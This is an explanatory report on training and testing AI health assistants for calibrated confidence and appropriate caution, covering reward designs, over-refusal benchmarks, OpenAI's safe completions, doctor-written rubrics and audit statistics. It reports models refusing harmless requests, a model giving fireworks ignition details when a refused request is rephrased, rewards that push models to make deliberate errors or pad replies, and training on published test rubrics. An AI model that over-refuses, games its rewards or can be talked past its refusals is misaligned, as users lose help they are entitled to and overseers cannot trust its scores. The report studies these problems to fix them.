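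In October, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) added a second number, r, for the model's confidence in its reasoning, alongside q, its confidence in its answer. When the answer is right, the model loses a multiple of (q − r)², which discourages high confidence in an answer when its confidence in the reasoning is low. When the answer is wrong, it loses a multiple of r². The model was trained on maths, and the table shows its results on other kinds of questions.

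| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost and was somewhat better calibrated. But its AUROC of 0.54 was barely better than chance. The model had learned to express lower confidence overall, but had learned little about which answers were likely to be wrong. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.69.

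RLCR's guarantee also no longer holds with the extra terms. If both multiples equal k and the model chooses r to maximize its reward, the best confidence to state is p ÷ (1 + kp(1 − p)), which is below p, the true probability of being right, for any uncertain answer. With k = 0.5, a model that is 60% likely to be right maximizes its reward by stating about 54%. This bias may be harmless in a model that is usually too confident, but developers should know about it.

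### From numbers to words

A percentage works better for a quiz answer than for three paragraphs about back pain, and readers disagree about what "probably" means. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by judging a text by its effect on readers. It defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts. For example, the answers they give a 40% chance should be right 40% of the time.

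The researchers first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model merged these into a single paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared, and the researchers then trained Llama to write paragraphs like that. During later reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. The reward is −0.51 if that probability is 60% and −2.30 if it is 10%.

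Tan and colleagues found that using a logarithmic reward for confidence alone made accuracy collapse. Here, a logarithmic reward doesn't give the model a reason to make deliberate mistakes, because the reader forecasts the true answer rather than judging whether the model's answer is right. Llama trained this way was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and its accuracy was similar. This also held for biomedical questions and biographies.

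Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, asked only whether the reader would accept the answer. One model wrote ten replies to each trivia question, and a second model played the listener. The researchers removed the answer from each reply, so the listener had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. Training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

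When people judged the replies, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after this training without rejecting significantly more right ones, which randomly placed hedges can't achieve. The experiment used trivia, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to a worried patient. The training also taught the model to sound authoritative and add detail when it was likely to be right, which will make its remaining confident errors more persuasive.

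Later researchers have moved towards marking uncertainty in specific parts of a reply. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and others that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and rewards the score according to whether the sentence is true. This would suit long health answers if there is a reliable way to check each sentence.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18%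 to 29%. The marker triggers a program to look something up before the model gives its final answer, which may help users more than a well-worded hedge would.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these methods need someone or something to mark answers right or wrong. That is easy for maths and trivia, but the doctors who reviewed the asthma case in the triage tests disagreed about whether the patient could wait. If a developer trains a model on one doctor's marks, the model learns to predict whether that doctor would agree with it, so "90% sure" means only a 90% chance that the doctor would agree. A reward that allows only right or wrong also can't give partial credit to a reply that names the right medicine but omits the one interaction that matters.

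When a question leaves out facts needed to answer it, Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near 0%. An assistant that can talk to the user would often do better to ask for the missing fact, but none of these rewards gives credit for asking a good question.

Calibration also transfers unevenly to new subjects, as the results on unfamiliar questions show. Most of the experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial assistants, so it is uncertain how much those assistants would benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results in the triage tests suggest that a company should measure calibration on its own users' questions even after training for it.

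Companies also train assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and raters may prefer confident prose, though there is little evidence for this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and others, which attributed the poorer calibration of models trained on human feedback to rating data in which hedged answers score lower. A preference for confidence would also fit the result of the question-and-answer game, in which far fewer players wanted to work with the unsure AI again. If raters do mark down honest doubt, training on their ratings could undo earlier training for calibration, so developers should measure calibration again on the version they release.

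## Training caution without needless refusal

When a test gives no marks for "I don't know", developers end up with models that guess. Safety training can instead make models too cautious. If the raters or programs that score a model's replies penalize harmful answers but not refusals, the model learns to refuse whenever a topic looks risky.

Suppose a helpful answer earns h points, a harmful one loses L, and a refusal scores 0. If the scorer has a probability q of judging an answer harmful, answering earns on average

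(1 − q) × h − q × L

With h = 1 and L = 9, answering gains points on average as long as q is below 10%. But if the scorer gives no credit for helpfulness on sensitive topics, h is 0 and answering loses points on average, however small q is. The rater doesn't have the headache or need the advice, so a needless refusal does the rater no harm.

### A safe question that sounds dangerous

Someone with back pain asks, "What's the most paracetamol I can take in a day?" A person planning an overdose might use nearly the same words. If most of the training examples that mention large amounts of a medicine end in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees such words. Yet the answer is on the packet, and knowing it prevents overdoses. A good reply might be:

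"For most adults, the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours. That's eight 500 mg tablets, no more than two at a time and at least four hours apart. If your packet gives a lower limit, follow that. Count cold and flu remedies too, because many contain paracetamol. Ask a pharmacist first if you weigh under 50 kg, have liver problems or drink heavily. If you've already taken more than the limit, get medical help now, even if you feel fine."

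The last sentence also helps someone who has taken too many tablets and doesn't want to admit it.

OpenAI researchers found that the wording of a request could determine whether the company's o3 model answered it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". Someone with a bad purpose could therefore get the details just by rephrasing the request, while an honest hobbyist who asked more bluntly would be refused.

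### How often current assistants refuse

Early tests of over-refusal used safe questions that contain alarming words. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), plus 200 unsafe questions for contrast. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts that a language model generated.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that the small model Mistral-7B refused 12 of 913 hard OR-Bench prompts (1.33%) and a safety-trained system refused 17 (1.86%). Such low rates are hard to interpret without a matching test on dangerous requests, because a model that answered everything would score a perfect 0%. The test detects refusals by comparing the start of each reply with stock phrases, so it counts a reply that opens with a refusal but then answers the question, and misses one that pleasantly avoids answering.

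Outright refusals of medical questions have almost disappeared. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused in about 2 of 3,600 replies (0.06%), and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused in 0.44% of replies, and 14 of its 16 or so refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, so an English-only test would have missed nearly all of them.

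*HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. Under that rule, a reply that discusses paracetamol for three paragraphs without giving the dose limit isn't a refusal. When the chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' study gave no number for "rare" or "common", they left out what the patient had asked for, but few of those replies would have counted as refusals.

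*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that refuses even safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A reply that hedges and omits key details gets a 2. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and professionals see refusals in mental health support, also counts replies that steer the conversation to another topic as refusals. That seems right when someone has just described a bad night and the assistant changes the subject, even if the developer regards the reply as helpful.

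Models can also refuse too little. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions in which the researchers had altered the treatment or the evidence. A language model checked 1,600 of the answers and found no refusals, even to potentially hazardous questions, although it was told to count replies that gave only general safety advice as refusals. Altered evidence in the prompt often misled the models. The models had to answer in a set format, which probably discouraged them from objecting.

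Refusal is more common when a model controls something physical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients, and they refused 11.9% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models did. Some reluctance makes sense because a robot can hurt a patient before anyone corrects it, so these rates don't show how Claude answers questions about medication. But the models that followed the fewest harmful instructions generally refused no more harmless ones than less safe models did, so a developer can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

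### Training on matched pairs

A simple remedy is to train on pairs of requests that use the same alarming words but have different aims. One request might ask for the highest safe dose of paracetamol, and the other for a lethal dose. A model that reacts only to "dose" and "paracetamol" gets one of them wrong, so it has to learn to tell the aims apart.

Rewards can also discourage needless refusal. On prompts already known to be harmless, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages a score for helpfulness with a score for not refusing, so refusing lowers the model's reward. If the developer mislabels dangerous prompts as harmless, the same reward teaches the model to answer them. Pairs train a model to decide whether to answer, but deciding how much to include is often harder.

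### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the reply instead of the request. In the first of its two stages, a model receives a request and the written safety policy for its topic, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the requests, the reasoning and the remaining answers, leaving out the policy text, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

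The training examples teach the model to answer harmless requests in full. For a sensitive request, the model gives general guidance without instructions that someone could use to do harm. When even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward of

r = h × s

where h is the reply's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it serves the user's wider interests, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The scores in this table are invented.

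| Request and reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe dose, answered in full | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Highest safe dose, bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lethal dose, answered in full | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lethal dose, declined with concern and a crisis number | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied together, a model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful, and a safe but useless reply still gets a low score.

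Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On prompts with unclear intent, the safe-completion model was safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, while safety advice or a good alternative gets a higher one, so much of the gain reflects only more polite and useful refusals.

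Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They also found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A separate test on biological risks, the closest of these tests to a student's question about laboratory work, included innocent questions that sounded dangerous. The two models were equally safe on that test, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

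None of this shows that safe completions reduce over-refusal in medicine, since the main test covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information. On the fireworks request that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld every figure and suggested consulting a licensed professional and the manufacturer's data sheet. This may well be the right tradeoff for explosives, but it gives the hobbyist less information than o3 did.

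OpenAI added safe completion to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in September 2025. Other developers have tried to improve refusals without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes, so that refusals come with explanations and alternatives. By design, it does not change which requests the model refuses, so a model that refused a parent's safe question about a fever would still refuse it, though more kindly.

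### Checklists written with doctors

A policy on crime and hate speech doesn't cover a reply that gives the paracetamol limit but fails to warn that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol. To train a model to include such warnings, doctors can write a checklist, or rubric, for each question, and a program can reward the model for each item its reply satisfies.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such checklists for 7,034 medical questions from real users, each with two AI answers. Three doctors chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 used their majority choice to draft a checklist, which one doctor revised and another had to approve. The work took 111 doctors 632 hours and cost about $15,000.

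All three doctors agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. They split two to one on the rest, so on average, two doctors agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448 ÷ 3). Doctors agreed with the original users' choices 60–64% of the time. So users' ratings are a somewhat worse guide to medical quality than a second doctor's, but doctors disagree often enough that a model can't satisfy them all.

To cover new questions without paying doctors each time, the researchers condensed the checklists into 119 principles. They sorted these by how urgent the case is, what kind of uncertainty it involves, whether the user has professional training, and which of 21 tasks the user wants done.

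The uncertainty categories separate cases that need different replies. A question about the usual paracetamol limit may already contain enough information to answer. If a user writes "I've had a terrible headache since this afternoon", the assistant should ask for the missing facts, which the user can supply. A breast lump needs an examination, and under the principles for such cases, the assistant should say so, avoid a firm diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more. The researchers also class the headache as conditionally emergent, because the assistant can't rule out something serious. Under the matching principle, it should use calm language and give ordered steps, including when and where to get urgent care.

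GPT-5.1 classified each new question, selected the matching principles and turned them into 7 to 20 checkable items. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with checklists written by doctors, and on the safety and ethics part of another medical test.

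| Model and training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| 4B, GPT-5.1's draft checklists | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| 4B, doctors' revised checklists | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| 4B, checklists from principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% |
| 4B, principles and 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% |
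| 30B, before training | 15.0% | 46.8% | 67.0% |
| 30B, principles and 16,872 more questions | 33.4% | 59.5% | 79.8% |

The trained 30B model scored 31.6% on the hard questions, slightly above o3. The drafts account for most of the small model's gain on these questions. Doctors' revisions added only 1.7 points, and the safety and ethics score was lower with them. The drafts did reflect some medical judgement, though, since GPT-5.1 already had the doctors' choice of answer.

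Training a model to copy good answers worked much worse. In a pilot, Lyu and colleagues trained the small model on answers written to satisfy HealthBench's checklists. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on new questions showed no lasting improvement.

Checklists can encourage padding. The prompt for the drafts called for items in "positive, additive form", so a reply could gain points for each useful thing it included but lose none for clutter. One principle does require the model to stay on task when writing for laypeople, which helps a little. A developer could also subtract points. Suppose the paracetamol checklist gives 5 points for the limit, 4 for counting other remedies, 3 for naming people who need a lower limit, and 4 for what to do after taking too much. A short reply with all four scores 16, and so does one that adds ten irrelevant warnings.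 If each irrelevant warning loses a point, the padded reply scores 6. If refusing loses 5 points, a refusal scores −5, so the scoring discourages both padding and refusal.

The penalties need as much care as the rewards, because they determine how likely a danger has to be before the model warns of it. The program that grades the replies also makes mistakes. Lyu and colleagues used a model that agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of checklist items.

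### What developers ask of their models

Training rewards need to be based on a written standard. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec's five core values are faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under honesty, a model should be truthful about what it is uncertain of. Under agency, it should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

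Under the new text, the model should raise "overlooked consequences" and help users reflect, but not decide for them what they really want, which would risk "paternalism or worse". For example, it should tell someone who plans to stop a medicine what could happen, and leave the decision to them. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that harmful instructions create a "direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

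Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that every principle supports the same answer, so they teach little about hard cases. This is a fair criticism for medicine. Everyone agrees that an assistant should warn a user about a dangerous drug interaction, but it is much less clear what it should do when the user has heard the warning, has no doctor and still wants a schedule for reducing the drug.

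Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's revision widened the difference between the two companies' approaches. The constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real downside and never as automatically safe. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. If 1,000 people ask for the maximum safe dose of paracetamol, most are in pain and a few may be in danger, and a full answer with advice about overdoses serves both groups. If they ask for a lethal dose, the best reply is different, because a small number of deaths would outweigh the curiosity of the rest.

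Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI also changes how cautious its models should be between revisions. Its *Model Release Notes* record that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary "dead ends" and caveats, and that the Spec gained a section in August called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Training can meet both aims if it removes repeated disclaimers and keeps statements of limits that matter to the case, but penalizing every caveat would remove those statements too.

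### Access and protection

People who favour fuller answers point out that a person who is refused an answer will search elsewhere or guess. Wealthier users can ring a doctor they know, so a rule that sends everyone to a professional most harms people who can't. Adults also make risky decisions about their own bodies all the time, and withholding a fact printed on a packet treats them as incapable of reading it.

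One reason for an assistant to hold back is that users may not be able to tell when its advice is wrong. In an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, many people were ready to follow dangerous drug advice. After a refusal, a person at least knows that the question is still open, whereas a confident wrong answer may stop them from looking further. Even a correct answer to the question asked can harm someone who didn't mention a kidney problem. And a company whose assistant answers millions of people can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices.

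Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requests. The assistant should decide mainly by considering what the person would do without the answer and whether they could use it safely unsupervised. By that standard, it can readily give the paracetamol limit but should not give a schedule for reducing an anti-seizure drug, because the right pace depends on the person's history and a mistake can kill. It should give a warning instead and help the person reach a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor tonight. Running out of tablets is urgent, so "ask your doctor" would be a poor reply.

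A partial answer can be worse than a full answer or a refusal if the user thinks it is complete. An assistant that describes in general terms how doctors lower a drug's dose should say that it has deliberately left out the specific amounts, and explain why. Otherwise the user may guess them.

### Age and profession

Age sometimes changes the correct answer. A child's dose of paracetamol depends on age or weight, and the adult limit could poison a toddler. If a parent might be asking on behalf of a child, the assistant needs the child's age before it gives a dose.

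Age can also change how much freedom the assistant should allow. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities, substance misuse or attempts to hide harm, and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. But a 15-year-old who has taken too many tablets still needs the overdose advice at once, and in blunter terms than an adult might need.

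A user's profession mostly affects the wording and detail of the answer they need. A nurse may want the dose per kilogram and the name of the antidote, while a layperson wants a number of tablets. *ClinAlign* sorts users partly by their professional framing and terminology, which is reasonable for choosing vocabulary. But the way someone writes is an imperfect sign of their profession, since a patient who has had an illness for twenty years may write like a specialist and a nurse with a migraine may write like a layperson.

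A user's stated profession is weak evidence when it would give them access to something dangerous, because anyone can claim it. Suppose 1,000 people ask about doses far above the safe limit. Fifty are nurses, and 40 of them say so. Another 30 people falsely claim to be nurses. Then 40 of the 70 people who make the claim, or 57%, are telling the truth. If people learn that the claim works and 300 make it falsely, the figure drops to 12%.

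A user's claim about themselves is easier to believe when it would lead to a more restricted answer. Few adults would pretend to be 14, for example, so an assistant can usually act on a stated age below 18. A hospital can check staff when they log in and tell the model that its users are clinicians, which is much better evidence than a user saying so in the chat. For most health questions, these claims don't change the answer. A nurse and a builder with back pain, for instance, have the same paracetamol limit.

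## Testing whether an assistant's caution is right

It takes a planned test, or audit, to find out whether an assistant warns the right people, although anyone can check a paracetamol limit it gives against the packet. Auditors have to measure how often the assistant misses a danger and how often it warns someone who is safe. They also have to compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, and find out whether people act sensibly after reading its replies.

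Counting cautious phrases takes little work, since a short program can search thousands of replies for "see a doctor", but the count doesn't show whether the right users got that advice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are in danger. Assistant A writes "see a doctor" to only those 100, while Assistant B writes it to 100 users who are safe. Both use the phrase in 10% of replies, but A makes no mistakes, while B misses every danger and gives 100 needless warnings. Counting "I'm not certain" has the same flaw, because the phrase could appear on 100 right answers or 100 wrong ones. Neither count measures what users did after reading the reply.

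### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, marks each reply against a checklist, or rubric, that doctors wrote for that particular conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how it works. There are 5,000 conversations with laypeople and health professionals, and each ends with a message that the model has to answer. Every item on the rubric carries between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is

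(points for all the items it meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points available)

and a negative result counts as 0.

The conversations fall into seven themes, three of which directly concern caution. Emergency referral tests whether the model sends people to urgent care when they need it and not otherwise. Context-seeking tests whether it notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Responding under uncertainty tests whether it expresses doubt when the case is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. The other themes cover global health, tasks with health data, the user's expertise and the right level of detail.

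Here is an invented example. A parent writes, "My three-week-old has a temperature of 38.3. How much paracetamol can I give her?" A baby that young with a fever needs urgent medical care, because the fever may be the only early sign of a serious infection. Suppose one assistant gives this long reply:

"Babies often run warm, so dress her lightly and check again in the morning. I can't examine her, and a fever at this age can sometimes mean a serious infection, so please consult a doctor if you're worried. Call an ambulance if she goes limp or struggles to breathe."

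Another gives a short one: "Take her to an emergency department now. At three weeks old, a fever can mean a serious infection."

| Item | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent in the first two sentences to get urgent care now | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that the fever could mean a serious infection | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +4 | 4 | 0 |
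| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 20 available | 2 | 16 |
| Score | | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A phrase count would rank the long reply as more cautious. Without the negative item, the long reply would score 0.5 despite giving advice that could kill the baby.

Doctors can't read 5,000 replies every time a developer changes a model, so a language model decides whether each reply meets each item.

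On HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 conversations that were most difficult for models, GPT-5 scored 0.46, GPT-5.2 scored 0.42, GPT-5.1 scored 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02. Each score is an average share of points, so 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the replies were safe. All these models have since been replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for DR. INFO, but their own company makes it, so someone outside the company should repeat that test.

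HealthBench Professional, a successor released in 2026, focuses on health professionals' work, so it is less useful for judging how an assistant responds to a frightened parent.

### Objections to rubric grading

A total score can hide a missed emergency. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse fast and that their oxygen is dropping. DR. INFO's reply lacked a clear early instruction to get emergency help, which was worth 5 points, but it earned 5 points for staying relevant and so scored 0.5. Giving such failures more weight makes them easier to see in the score. In another of their examples, about a patient with haemophilia who was still bleeding, the reply missed 10 points for the same omission, lost another 10 as a penalty, and scored 0. An auditor should still report missed emergencies as a separate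 count, because an average over thousands of replies will hide them.

Rubrics can also end up only counting phrases. One user demanded a definitive cause for a headache and refused to give more detail. DR. INFO replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little information and recommended seeing a professional. It got full marks for "appropriate hedging" and for the recommendation. Neither item required it to name any warning signs, so a standard disclaimer could have earned the same marks.

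Models make mistakes when marking replies, but for judging urgency, a model seems to be about as reliable as a second person. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged how urgent a reply made a case sound, and two of the researchers judged 132 of the same replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels on 74.8–83.8% of them, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73.3%. This is reassuring about the model but less so about the task, since the researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the replies.

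The choice of test cases also matters. Linzmayer and colleagues relabelled HealthBench's emergency-referral conversations, and 188 of the 250 with a single agreed level of urgency were emergencies. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would be right on 75% of those 250.

Finally, OpenAI has published the rubrics, so developers can train on them. In the *ClinAlign* pilot, similar training brought lasting gains only on the questions used in training. An auditor therefore needs some cases that no developer has seen.

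### Cases on which doctors disagree

AcuityBench, released in May 2026, tests only whether a model gets the urgency right. It combines 914 cases from five public collections, including HealthBench, Reddit posts and the scenarios that Ramaswamy and colleagues used to test ChatGPT Health, and it uses the same four levels of care as their study. A panel of 20 emergency physicians labeled 667 of the cases, with five physicians rating each case independently. The other cases kept the labels from their original collections.

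Physicians broadly agreed on 697 cases but accepted two neighbouring levels for 170 of them. The table covers the other 527, which each have one right answer. Each of 12 models answered every case five times in two ways, by picking a level and by replying as it would to a user.

| Model | Picked the right level | Undertriaged when picking | Undertriaged in its reply | Overtriaged in its reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
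| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 35.7% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 12 models at picking a triage level, but its ordinary replies recommended less urgent care than was needed in a quarter of the cases. In emergencies, the models often opened with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and put the reasons to go to hospital further down. That fits the format effects in the earlier triage tests. Whether this ordering harms anyone depends on whether people read to the end, which no benchmark of this kind can measure.

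The physicians split on the other 217 cases. For these, Linzmayer and colleagues tested whether a model's answers were as spread out as the physicians'. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels that answers would have to move for the two spreads to match. Suppose 40% of physicians would see a patient within weeks, 40% within 24–48 hours and 20% immediately, and a model picks 24–48 hours every time. To match the physicians, 40% of the model's answers would have to move one level to "within weeks" and 20% one level to "immediately", so the distance is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The 12 models' distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, or nearly a whole level, and their answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians' judgements.

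Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a second panel of five physicians wouldn't exactly match the first either. A model with a perfect score on this measure could still be a bad assistant. It could match the physicians by sending 20% of identical patients to hospital at random and telling 40% to wait for weeks. Each user sees only one reply, so it would be better for the assistant to give them all the same advice and mention the disagreement: "Doctors might differ on whether this can wait until tomorrow. I'd go today, because you live alone and it could get worse overnight."

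GPT-5.4 seems able to explain such disagreements. The researchers showed it the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the source of the disagreement and choose a level. An expert who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases rated its explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its chosen level in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in only 6.

### Designing an audit

An auditor can test for both missed and needless warnings by writing pairs of messages that differ in one danger sign. One message might read, "My daughter is three weeks old. She has a temperature of 38.3 but is drinking well and seems fine otherwise. What should I do?" The matching message changes "weeks" to "years", which makes care at home reasonable. An assistant passes the pair only if it sends the baby to hospital and doesn't send the three-year-old. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital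 gets half the messages right but passes no pairs. A third version could leave out the age to test whether the assistant asks for it.

Each message needs several wordings, such as a calm one, a panicky one and one full of spelling mistakes. A clinician should confirm that they all contain the same medical facts, since dropping a word like "suddenly" can remove the danger sign.

The auditor also has to send each message many times. If an assistant fails on 10% of attempts, the auditor has a 59% chance of seeing no failures in five attempts (0.9⁵). With 20 attempts, that chance falls to 12%.

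Testing through the programming interface is quick, but the auditor should repeat at least part of the test in the app the public uses, because the app may add the company's instructions, saved memories, medical records or a crisis banner. Only a test in the app could have shown that ChatGPT Health's banner disappeared when a message included normal blood results. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, so the auditor should record the date and settings and keep every reply.

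Fifty pairs in four wordings, with five attempts each in both the app and the interface, produce 4,000 replies. If two clinicians spend two minutes each on every reply, the marking takes 267 hours. It takes less clinician time if a model marks every reply first and the clinicians then mark only the replies it flags as dangerous, plus a few hundred chosen at random. The random sample shows how often the model fails to flag a dangerous reply.

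The clinicians should decide the right level of care before they see any replies, and mark the replies without knowing which assistant or version wrote them. Otherwise someone who distrusts a company may mark its product down. Two clinicians can mark each reply separately and a third can settle disputes, but the auditor should publish how often the first two disagreed. The auditor can also use the marks to calculate the calibration error of the assistant's stated confidence.

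The last stage needs lay users, who describe a case in their own words and then say what they would do. Simulated patients are no substitute, because in Bean and colleagues' experiment they did considerably better than real people. A control group should use whatever they would normally use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between the two groups, each needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

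people, where p is the share who make the right choice. For a 10-point difference around 50%, that is 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 400 per group. The sample should include people who read slowly or rarely use chatbots.

### Two failures in 50 cases

Suppose an assistant misses the danger in 2 of 50 emergencies. The best single estimate of its failure rate is 4%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing two failures or fewer is

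(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ + 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

At p = 13.7% this comes to 0.025, so if the true rate were higher than that, two or fewer failures would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If the rate were below 0.5%, two or more failures would also occur less than 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, or from 1 missed emergency in 200 to about 1 in 7.

With ten times as many cases and the same failure rate (20 in 500), the interval would narrow to about 2.5–6%. Even with no failures in 50 cases, the true rate could be almost 6%, and it takes 299 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In the breathing study, GPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 emergencies, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

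Repeating the same 50 cases 20 times gives 1,000 replies but much less information than 1,000 different cases would. If a model fails a case once, it will probably fail it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per case and ρ is how strongly replies to the same case resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 20 replies per case and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 1,000 replies are worth about 95 independent ones. In the test of ChatGPT Health, for example, most of the missed emergencies came from variants of one asthma case.

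### Checks after release

If 300 million people each ask an assistant one health question a week and 1 reply in 10,000 misses a danger, 30,000 people a week get such a reply. A developer who reads 1,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of them. The developer would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Developers need to sample conversations in two ways. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often common faults occur. To find rare, serious faults, developers can use a program to pick out conversations that mention chest pain or an overdose, or in which the user later reports ending up in hospital. Those conversations can't show how common a fault is, because the program selected them for signs of danger.

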